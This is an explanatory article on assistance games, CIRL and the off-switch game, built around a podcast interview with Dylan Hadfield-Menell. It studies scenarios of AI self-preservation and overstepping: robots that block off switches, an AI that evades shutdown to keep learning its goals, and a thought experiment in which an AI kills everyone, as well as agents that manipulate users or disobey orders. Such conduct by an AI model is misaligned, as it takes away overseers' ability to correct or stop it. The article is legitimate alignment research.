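# AXRP Episode 8: Dylan Hadfield-Menell on assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

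## The interview and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine working for a person. Its two players, a human and a robot (which stands for any AI system), act in the same world and share the human's goal. Only the human knows that goal at the start, so the robot has to learn about it from what the human does.

On 8 June 2021, the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP) published an interview about these games with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was finishing a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and about to join MIT as an assistant professor. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.) The host, Daniel Filan, was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Hadfield-Menell also came from CHAI (CHAI, *Two New AXRP Episodes*, 2021). Stuart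 Russell advised both men.

The interview covers three papers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the simplest formal assistance game, usually called CIRL. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is about when a robot in such a game has reason to let a person switch it off. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the goal a designer writes down as evidence about her actual goal.

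### From planning to inferring goals

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in AI. It consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores how good states or actions are. Solving one means finding the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that yields the most reward over time. The reward function is taken as given, so somebody has to supply it.

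The model leaves out the designer who writes the robot's objective. In an earlier Future of Life Institute interview, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell described how people actually get robots to vacuum rooms. A designer writes down an objective, runs the optimizer, checks the robot's behaviour, then edits the objective and runs the optimizer again. Researchers tend to draw a box around the optimizer and call that the AI, but he wanted the box to include both the person and the machine.

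Inverse reinforcement learning is a partial solution. It reverses planning by taking behaviour as input and inferring a reward function that would explain it. In the Bayesian version, the robot starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions. As it observes behaviour, it shifts probability towards the reward functions that make that behaviour likely.

Suppose a robot watches someone's morning routine and correctly infers a reward function that puts a high value on drinking coffee. If it adopts that function as its own, it will try to drink coffee, but the person wanted it to make the coffee while she washes her face. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective always the reward *for the human* and using observation only to improve its estimate of that reward.

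A second, deeper flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would show it where the spare beans are and explain what to do when the pot has sat too long on the hot plate, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that none of this fits the standard framework, because explaining and asking are not efficient ways of getting coffee.

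### The game

A CIRL game adds a second player to a Markov decision process. Formally it is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $S$ is the set of world states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the probability of the next state once both have acted. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and each θ specifies one reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. $P_0$ is the probability distribution over the first state and θ, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

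The game begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, so the robot's prior is common knowledge, but only the human sees θ. At every step, the players look at the current state, choose their actions, and see what the other chose. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, and the world moves to its next state. The robot's policy may depend only on past states and actions, so the robot cannot infer θ from its reward.

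When the human teaches and the robot learns, they do so because a better estimate of θ helps the robot increase the reward they share. The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning. The robot's uncertainty about θ can also give it a reason to accept being switched off.

The model treats θ as fixed and assumes the human knows it from the start. Filan asked how realistic that was. Hadfield-Menell replied that θ could represent something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, which may well be stable but which she may not be able to observe, or how she feels today, which she can observe well enough but which changes. He accepted that the model is wrong but thought it might still be useful.

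Games in which two partners hold different private information are usually very hard to solve, because a good move depends on guesses about what the partner has observed and what the partner is guessing. The general problem is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

CIRL avoids the worst of this because only θ is hidden from the robot, and both players see every later state and action. A hypothetical coordinator who sees only this public record could instruct both players, giving the robot an action and the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible θ. This turns the two-player game into a one-player problem with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. The robot's current probability distribution over θ captures everything the public record reveals about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude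 that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and that distribution, so the robot does not need to remember how it reached its belief.

The saving is exponential, but the remaining problem can still be hard. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, tables to choose from at each step. The coordinator is also hypothetical. An optimal pair of policies is the best the human and robot could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ, and "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that nobody can program a person to follow her half of such an agreement.

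### Why an expert is not the best teacher

A small example about office supplies shows what the human gains by thinking about the robot. The human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1. It learns nothing more about θ once its turn comes, so its best policy is to act as though θ were the mean of its belief.

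Let θ be 0.49, so that the human very slightly prefers staples.

| | Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| Teacher | 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

The expert maximizes the reward from her own turn by making two staples. A robot that expects an expert learns from this only that θ is below one half, so it uses the average, 0.25, as its estimate and makes only staples. The teacher gives up 0.02 of reward on her own turn to signal that she is close to indifferent, and gains 4.1 on the robot's turn.

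If the human makes two staples and the robot makes 90, the total is worth 92(1 − θ), while the balanced choice is worth 51 whatever θ is. The two are equal at θ = 41/92, and by symmetry the balanced choice equals making only paperclips at θ = 51/92. Between those values the human should make one of each, whereas a pure expert would do so only at θ = 1/2. Acting optimally in isolation is therefore not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects that behaviour. In this example, though, teaching adds only about 0.27 to a total of 69, averaged over all values of θ.

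Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a larger effect in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each run, the human steers through a grid while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and steers alone. The reward is computed from 3 or 10 features of the state, each measuring closeness to a fixed point on the grid. The researchers drew 500 values of the reward parameter θ at random and compared two kinds of demonstration for each. The expert demonstrator collected as much reward as it could. The instructive demonstrator balanced reward against following a path whose features resembled those the robot would expect, on average, from someone with that θ.

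In the illustrated example, the expert walks straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive path visits both good areas. Across the whole sample, instructive demonstrations reduced the reward the robot lost through its mistakes and two measures of distance between the inferred and true reward, compared with expert demonstrations (F > 962, p < 0.0001 for all three). The advantage on the two distance measures was larger with 3 features than with 10. In a follow-up, the robot did best when it expected a moderately noisy human. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

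Both demonstrators in the experiment were programs rather than people, and the instructive one had the robot's learning method built into it. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a well-informed teacher can achieve, but it did not test whether ordinary users teach that way.

A decade later, Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a case in which the expert assumption loses the human far more than a few staples. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants A and puts her block at the side. An expert who wanted B would have done the same with probability one half, so the robot's belief in A rises only from its starting value $b$ to $2b/(1+b)$. If $b$ was under a third, the result is under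 a half, and the robot puts its block on top, which makes B. If the human had put her block on top instead, the robot would have put its block at the side, which also makes B, so no move gets her shape A.

A robot that expects to be taught interprets the same moves differently. Someone who wanted B would lose nothing by starting on top, so the robot can infer from a first block at the side that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fisac prove that whenever each goal has its own signalling action, and the human loses nothing by signalling, a single round of this reasoning reaches an optimal solution of the whole game. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions. The human and the robot must, however, arrive at the same code for which action signals which goal.

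### What Hadfield-Menell claims for the framework

In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell makes modest claims for assistance games, calling them "first and foremost" an analytical tool. A researcher fixes a strategy for the person and one for the robot, states assumptions about the world and the goals people might have, and works out how well the pair does. The researcher can then compare ways of conveying a goal, such as demonstrating it, labelling examples or writing a reward function, and see how badly each goes wrong when the person makes mistakes.

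This rests on a distinction between objective information, which is about how the world will unfold, perhaps in response to what the robot does, and normative information, which is about how to value the possibilities. In 2019, Hadfield-Menell explained that normative information worries him more because a robot that starts with the wrong physics can correct it by observation, but by default nothing it observes will correct a wrong objective. An ordinary Markov decision process has no channel for normative information, since the reward is given. An assistance game has one, but it is narrow because people cannot think through every situation a machine might meet. Hadfield-Menell concludes that how fast a system changes the world should depend on how much it has learned about what people want.

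Filan asked whether the framework was meant for a single task, such as designing a computer chip, or for everything a person cares about. Hadfield-Menell said it was meant for both, and that the difference lies mostly in what the robot can do. A robot that can only lay out circuits gains nothing from learning its user's views on music, so a robot following the optimal policy won't try to learn them.

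Hadfield-Menell says that taking current technology and designing it as the solution to an assistance game "will not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own". Such a system would have to track its uncertainty about objectives by Bayesian inference, and he thought the inference methods of 2021 could not do this in any system capable enough to be dangerous. The theory can still guide research, above all toward estimating uncertainty about what people value. He also expects nearer-term benefits. A company like Facebook could give its recommender richer goals than clicks, and designers would plan from the outset for oversight that continues after release. The case for lower existential risk is therefore indirect, since it depends on analysis now leading to better designs later, and the 2016 results do not test it.

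Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity, summarized the episode in the Alignment Newsletter and added a reservation. For large neural networks, he liked assistance games as a way of thinking about how a system should behave once deployed, but found it less clear what they imply for training, when there is mostly no human in the loop. The distinction matters because a large network gets its behaviour from training, and many different internal procedures can fit the same training data. A designer who wants the finished network to keep several hypotheses about its user's goal open may therefore have no way to build that in.

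### How far such games can be solved

One answer is to train the network in an assistance game with a simulated human. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) did this in a world modelled on the building game Minecraft. The human has a house in mind, and the assistant helps build it without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

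They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, but it failed. An assistant that does not know the plan mostly places wrong blocks at first, so PPO learned to build almost nothing, and even the best-tuned version completed only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. AlphaZero's search requires the reward and the next state, which in an assistance game both depend on the hidden θ. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts which block belongs at each place and what the human will do next, and the search uses those predictions to plan. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the simulated human's work from 200 actions to 158.

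The simulated human has to resemble real ones. Models that assumed people act near-optimally for their goal predicted real players badly and built much faster than they did. The most useful model combined imitation of real players with some planning. Using that model, the researchers compared their assistant with two others trained the way companies train language models, with pretraining on simulated building sessions and then supervised fine-tuning, in which the network imitates a human expert acting as the assistant.

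| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players agreed with the ranking, giving the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human helper 4.0 on a five-point scale of helpfulness. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were struck by how it responded to correction, removing the remaining misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two.

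The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to imitate, and because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test against full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours what they rate highly. They hope to replace that technique, and they argue that it does not transfer easily to this game. Still, the result removes one old objection, that assistance games can be solved only in toy problems.

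AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to come near the optimum. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, the human sees a new θ and acts, the assistant responds after seeing only the action, and both receive a reward. Over enough rounds, the two learners' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the average reward from the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight.

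The proof relies on diminishing returns. The assistant has one response to each human action, and the human picks the action-and-response pair that best suits her current θ. Each new pair adds less value the more pairs she already has to choose from, and good approximation methods exist for problems with this property. After $T$ rounds, the total shortfall against the 63% (1 − 1/e) benchmark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing policy changes. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

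That ceiling is a worst case over all games, so it does not conflict with the exact solutions that Lazarski and Fisac found for theirs. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant sees the true reward after every round, which never happens in CIRL. An assistant that receives an accurate score for each of its actions already has much of the normative information that assistance games assume it lacks.

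Shah's suggestion to use the framework at deployment now has an implementation too. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) add assistance-game reasoning to a language model without training it further. Given an ambiguous request, their program, REVOIR, has the model propose several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act with that answer. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the burden on the user. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards,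 it often skipped the question.

The users were again simulated, this time by a language model. Exact planning is still infeasible in this setting, and REVOIR looks only a step or so ahead. Its belief about θ is a short list of guesses written by the model, and weighing those guesses cannot identify an intention that never appears on the list. This falls short of the inference Hadfield-Menell thought dangerous systems would need.

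## The off-switch game: when a robot has reason to let itself be stopped

Almost any task gives a robot a reason to stay on, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". When Russell debated existential risk with other AI researchers in 2014 and 2015, they often replied that a misbehaving machine could be switched off. Some held that a machine would have no reason to resist unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out to show why that view is wrong.

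Filan asked whether the paper had convinced the people it was aimed at. "Not really," Hadfield-Menell said, though he did not think the argument was at fault. Many of his opponents had wanted to protect research funding from another "AI winter" like the one that followed the hype of the 1980s, but by 2021 they were busier with critics of existing systems. But he thought papers like this one had helped make existential risk less taboo in the field.

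For the other side, he recommended a long blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, which the AXRP (2021) episode notes identify as "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI". Brooks (2017) argues that the dangerous machine could never exist, because a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people gave it would also understand the trouble it was causing them. He expects people to meet many annoying and belligerent machines before any murderous one, and to adjust both the machines and the world around them as they go. He also thinks proofs of safety are a vain hope. Large teams cannot prove even a 1,000-line program secure against hackers, he says, and people lived with horses for thousands of years without any theorems about them.

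A robot can understand that people object to what it is doing without having a reason to stop. A robot rewarded only for fetching coffee may predict that its owner will reach for the off switch, and the better it predicts this, the sooner it can block her. "The Off-Switch Game" examines what objective and beliefs would make the robot treat her reaching for the switch as a reason to stop.

### Act, ask or switch off

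The game lasts one round. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. She knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also tell her what it proposes and wait. She then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. Hadfield-Menell explained that the robot must be able to bypass her oversight because the model's purpose is to find out when a robot would do so.

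Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets an action worth $U$ go ahead. The robot's incentive to ask is the expected value of asking minus the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A rational human allows the action only if it is good, so asking yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The gain from asking, Δ, is therefore 4, and all of it comes from the cases in which she switches the robot off.

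Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, whatever the robot believes. Δ is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. The result is closely related to a decision theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

This works only if the human's choice depends on $U$. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would yield only 2 in the example, because lightning stops good actions as often as bad ones. The robot would then do better to act at once.

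The robot's uncertainty matters just as much. If it is certain that $U$ is positive and knows its value, the formula reduces to Δ = −$U$(1 − π($U$)), and all that asking can add is a mistaken refusal. If it is certain of a negative value, Δ = $U$π($U$), and asking can add only a mistaken approval. Neither expression can exceed zero, so a robot that is certain is at best indifferent to oversight, and only if the human makes no mistake. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print these two cases the wrong way round, but their conclusion is correct.)

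### When the human makes mistakes

People are not perfectly rational, so a robot sometimes should not defer to them. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell made a similar point about adults in the interview, saying that someone who has stopped paying attention to the road may take so long to understand the situation that the car's best guess is better than hers.

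Suppose the human in the example gives the wrong answer with probability ε, regardless of the stakes. Asking now yields 8(1 − ε) − 4ε, or 8 − 12ε, which beats acting only if ε is below 1/3. If the robot becomes more confident and gives the action a 99% chance of being good, acting yields 9.7 and asking yields 9.9 − 10.1ε, so the robot stops deferring once the error rate exceeds about 2%. The human is as reliable as before, but the robot now has so little to learn from her that even a small chance of error outweighs the benefit of asking.

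"The Off-Switch Game" uses a more forgiving model, the noisily rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets the action go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where β measures how noisy her choices are. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows she comes closer to tossing a coin. With β = 10, she would stop the good action 27% of the time but allow the bad one, where more is at stake, only 12% of the time. Asking her is worth about 5.4, still more than the 4 from acting. It stops paying when β reaches about 19, or about 2.6 if the robot is 99% confident.

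For a robot whose belief about $U$ is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is the expected loss if she did so at random. The opposing term is the benefit of her choices tracking $U$, which equals the robot's uncertainty, σ², times the average of the slope π′. This slope measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as it gets better.

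The belief in the example has mean 4 and standard deviation 12. For a Gaussian belief with the same mean and standard deviation, and a rational human, Δ = 4.53 − 1.48 = 3.05. Halving the standard deviation cuts Δ to 0.91. If the mean is zero, the subtracted term is also zero, and the robot should ask even a very noisy human as long as she is somewhat more likely to allow better actions than worse ones.

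### How uncertain should the robot be?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider how uncertain a designer should make a robot when she knows how values vary across her customers but not what a particular customer wants. The robot gets a noisy signal of that customer's $U$, and the designer can make it treat the signal as more or less reliable. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty is what Bayes' rule implies. Beyond that point, more uncertainty makes it more inclined to ask but less useful, since a robot with no idea what the customer wants cannot pick a sensible action to propose. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

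Too little uncertainty makes a robot hard to correct, but adding more for safety has drawbacks that the designer must consider, and these are likely to grow as AI systems face more complex decisions.

She also has to decide how reliable the robot should assume people are. Hadfield-Menell recalled that the paper had compared overestimating that reliability with underestimating it. He started to say which was safer, then lost confidence and said he would have to reread that part. Filan suggested that listeners read the paper to find out. The paper's experiment in fact varies the robot's uncertainty, not its estimate of human reliability, but the formula mostly answers the question.

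Overrating the human's rationality always makes the robot more willing to defer. Its effect on utility can go either way:

| Human's real error rate | Rate the robot assumes | Robot's choice | Value obtained | Value of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | Ask | 2 | 4 (act) |
| 10% | 40% | Act | 4 | 6.8 (ask) |

If the worst outcome is what matters, overrating her looks safer only when the robot would otherwise act. In that case, acting at once leads to the −20 in 20% of cases, while asking a human who tosses a coin leads to it in 10%. If the action had only an even chance of being good, its expected value would be −5, and a robot that did not ask would switch itself off. Asking the coin-tosser would then lead to the −20 in 25% of cases and lose 2.5 on average, while switching off would lose nothing.

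### A robot that has learned everything it can

The game was partly a response to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, which means that a system tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. They looked for a way to change an agent's utility function so that the agent would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. One method, utility indifference, compensates the agent for the utility it loses by being shut down. In the running example, the robot would receive 4 if the human switched it off, the same as it expects from acting, so it would gain nothing by blocking the switch.

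An indifferent agent would gain nothing by protecting the switch either. Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control* that such an agent may have no reason to maintain equipment that only matters during shutdown, to make sure it gets the right instruction, or to avoid building other agents that resist shutdown. By contrast, a robot in the off-switch game wants the human's decision because it is informative. Hadfield-Menell traces the difference to the two models' assumptions about beliefs. Soares and colleagues' agent can learn nothing more about its utility, and their model contains no human it could learn from.

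Filan saw a problem with this contrast. A robot that learns from human behaviour will eventually have learned all it can from that behaviour. After that, a press of the switch gives it no new information, and the robot is back in the situation Soares and colleagues described.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made a stronger version of the objection, which he calls "fully updated deference". Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that thinks one of three utility functions is the true one. It starts to pursue one of them, sees its programmers move towards the off switch, and concludes that the true function must be one of the other two. It could guess between them or pursue a mixture. But if no single outcome is good by both standards, it may do better to shut down, because the programmers will go on to pursue whichever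 is right. For example, if the mixture would achieve 50% of what is possible and the programmers would achieve 60%, shutting down is the best of these options.

But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself. If this would achieve close to 100%, it is far better than shutdown, so an AI that foresees this has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain.

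Making the AI's uncertainty about the utility function impossible to resolve does not keep it deferring to humans. The AI defers only because it thinks human behaviour depends on the true utility function, so it can learn about that function by watching the behaviour. If it thinks there is no connection, it has no reason to defer and will maximize the average of the functions it considers possible.

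None of this would matter if the AI were guaranteed to learn the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that has somehow become certain that people want a universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, but is uncertain which colour that is. Its programmers try to shut it down, arguing that it does not know the colour. It asks them, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

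Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument in the same post. Russell objected that it undervalues the step from writing down human values to writing down a procedure that finds them. In his analogy, a person who needs the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress by writing a correct algorithm instead of guessing. Yudkowsky agreed that such a procedure could help build an AI that never needs correcting, but said it does nothing to make a faulty one accept shutdown. Russell also maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

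Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that those reasons depend on the human's decision about the switch being the robot's only source of information about $U$. If there were other sources, they write, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide whether to act. This is almost the same as the extra option in Arbital's argument, so the theorem alone does not answer Yudkowsky.

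One of Hadfield-Menell's three replies to Filan was that people's preferences may drift, so the robot never finishes learning. Drift helps somewhat. If it kept the robot in the running example at 95% confidence instead of 99%, the robot would tolerate an error rate of 9.5% instead of 2%. But a robot that can track the drift by observation still has a reason to stay on and keep observing.

He also said that a robot does not need an off switch if its designers set up the inference correctly and it really has resolved its uncertainty. This is true under those conditions, but the objection concerns robots whose inference was set up wrongly, which is when people most need the switch.

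His remaining reply, the most far-reaching, was that it is probably a mistake to build systems that come ever closer to being fully rational agents. He suggested that AI researchers concentrated on achieving goals because machines were so bad at it in the 1960s and 1970s, and that managing goals may turn out to be just as important to intelligence. He may be right, but the theorem derives the robot's deference from the assumption that it maximizes expected utility, and this reply abandons that assumption. He admitted that it is "quite unclear" what researchers are assuming about these agents' beliefs.

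### When the robot knows things the human does not

Even a robot that knew exactly what someone valued might need an off switch, because it could be unaware of a fact she knows and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. The original game leaves out the opposite case, in which the robot has information she lacks, although a highly capable AI would probably have a lot of it.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player sees only part of the situation. In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant obtains some code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

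| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This yields 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the yield rises to 7/4. The best policy therefore sometimes involves acting without asking the human, even though she is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

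The theorem from the original game still holds as a special case. The robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows.

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks before running code. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run one kind of code without asking and to ask only about the other. She can then infer from the question which kind it has, and she knows enough to refuse in the one case where the code would crash her computer. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

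Letting the robot talk to the human first can also backfire. If the robot can report everything it has seen, it can always defer to her without loss. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, adding one more can turn a robot that always defers into one that hardly ever does. And if the human doesn't consider what the robot's choice to defer implies, more information can lead her to worse decisions, which could give the robot a reason to keep her less informed.

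In each of these cases except the last, bypassing the human gives her a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues caution that this gain could be illusory if the payoff function leaves out part of what she cares about. They also say they do not know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. Their model keeps several of the original assumptions, including a rational human, a single round and no penalty for asking.

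Carey and Everitt worked out what it would take for a CIRL agent to shut down at the right times. They call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever the human, given what she knows, would be better off if it did. They prove that a CIRL agent has this property under four conditions:

- it has learned the human's values from what it has observed;
- it fully controls whether it shuts down;
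- she never requests shutdown when letting it continue would be better;
- it knows everything that she has observed.

An agent can shut down at the right times without being obedient. A chatbot could manipulate its user, do the opposite of what she then told it, and still shut down exactly when that was best for her. Carey and Everitt need further conditions to get from shutdown alignment to obeying the requests she actually makes. The agent must not shut down every time, and its decision to shut down must reliably take effect. Shutting it down must not leave her worse off than a neutral baseline, which rules out an agent that has made itself indispensable. Whenever she asks it to shut down, or fails to ask when she should, it must think that shutdown might be the better choice.

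An agent that already knows her values and everything she has seen can meet that last condition only if her requests are never mistaken. Carey and Everitt conclude that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances and that CIRL agents can often fail to follow shutdown instructions.

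## What happens when the robot's assumptions about people are wrong

One of Carey and Everitt's conditions for safe shutdown is that the robot has learned the human's values. It can learn them only if its prior allows for them.

Suppose everything the human does is twice as likely under her true reward function as under the only alternative. If the robot initially thinks the alternative is 1,000 times as probable, ten observations are enough to make the true function the more probable one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A prior that is off by a factor of two takes one extra observation to correct. But if the prior gives the true function a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. The robot grows more confident in whichever remaining function best predicts her behaviour, even if none predicts it well.

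In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that the choice of prior depends on its purpose. A company with many users could fit the prior to data about them, while someone looking for worst cases should include as many reward functions as possible. He also mentioned a paper by Rohin Shah that starts from the state of the world when the robot is switched on and assumes that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. He thought a general account of priors would take at least a couple of doctoral theses.

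He was more interested in which features the reward functions should include. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, leaving one out is the same as setting its weight to zero. His example was Facebook, which had features for how much people engage with the site but none for how much they regret it. A company can add such a feature later, but discovering the unintended consequence takes a long time, and so does building a measure of it into the system.

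*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. The robot is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but assumes she has one. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there is no true function for the robot's prior to include. The essay still describes explicit uncertainty as an improvement on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

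### When an obedient robot does better

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied how missing features affect a robot that takes repeated orders. In each round, a noisily rational human orders one of 10 actions, and the robot can carry it out or choose another. Each action has 10 features, and θ gives each feature's weight in the reward. The researchers drew the weights and features at random. They compared an obedient robot, which follows every order, with one that infers θ from all the orders so far and takes whichever action looks best.

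"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if the robot's model is right, acting on the average of its belief about θ, the human's preferences, is never worse in expectation than obeying. It is strictly better unless the human is perfectly rational, because the robot can use her other orders to recognize a mistaken one. In the simulations, the inferring robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the optimal orders. A human who made more mistakes eventually gained more from the robot's inference, but the robot took longer to learn from her.

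The result can reverse when the robot's model lacks some of the features the person cares about. The inferring robot then disobeys more than it should and can do worse than the obedient one. Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient than the correct model would, but it still reaches the full advantage eventually because it learns that their weights are zero.

For example, suppose the robot knows of two features, and three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their rewards are −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. The last action is best if θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, the first is best if it is negative, and all three tie if it is zero. The middle action is never strictly best, so, ties aside, the robot will never follow an order to take it.

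The human may have a good reason for that order. Perhaps the middle action is the only quiet one, and a baby is asleep next door. If the robot's model had a third feature, quietness, with values 0, 1 and 0, a large enough weight on it would make the middle action best. A model with more features can explain more orders.

Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. Their test requires a robot that always picks the weights that make the orders it has received most likely. Such a robot obeys its first order if any weights could make the ordered action best. With 10 features and 10 randomly drawn actions, each action is best under some weights, so the robot should always obey a first order. With one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, so it would refuse a first order to take any of the other eight.

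The robot therefore begins with a trial period, ten orders long in the experiment, in which it always obeys. For each order, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, it stays obedient permanently. In the simulations, this robot did better than the plain inferring robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

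Choosing the most likely weights also protects a robot that misjudges how noisy the human is. Such a robot will get all the weights wrong by the same factor, which does not change which action is best. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over its beliefs, lacks this protection. Even where such rescaling does matter, a small misjudgement may do little harm. In the setting of *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the loss grows with the square of the mismatch.

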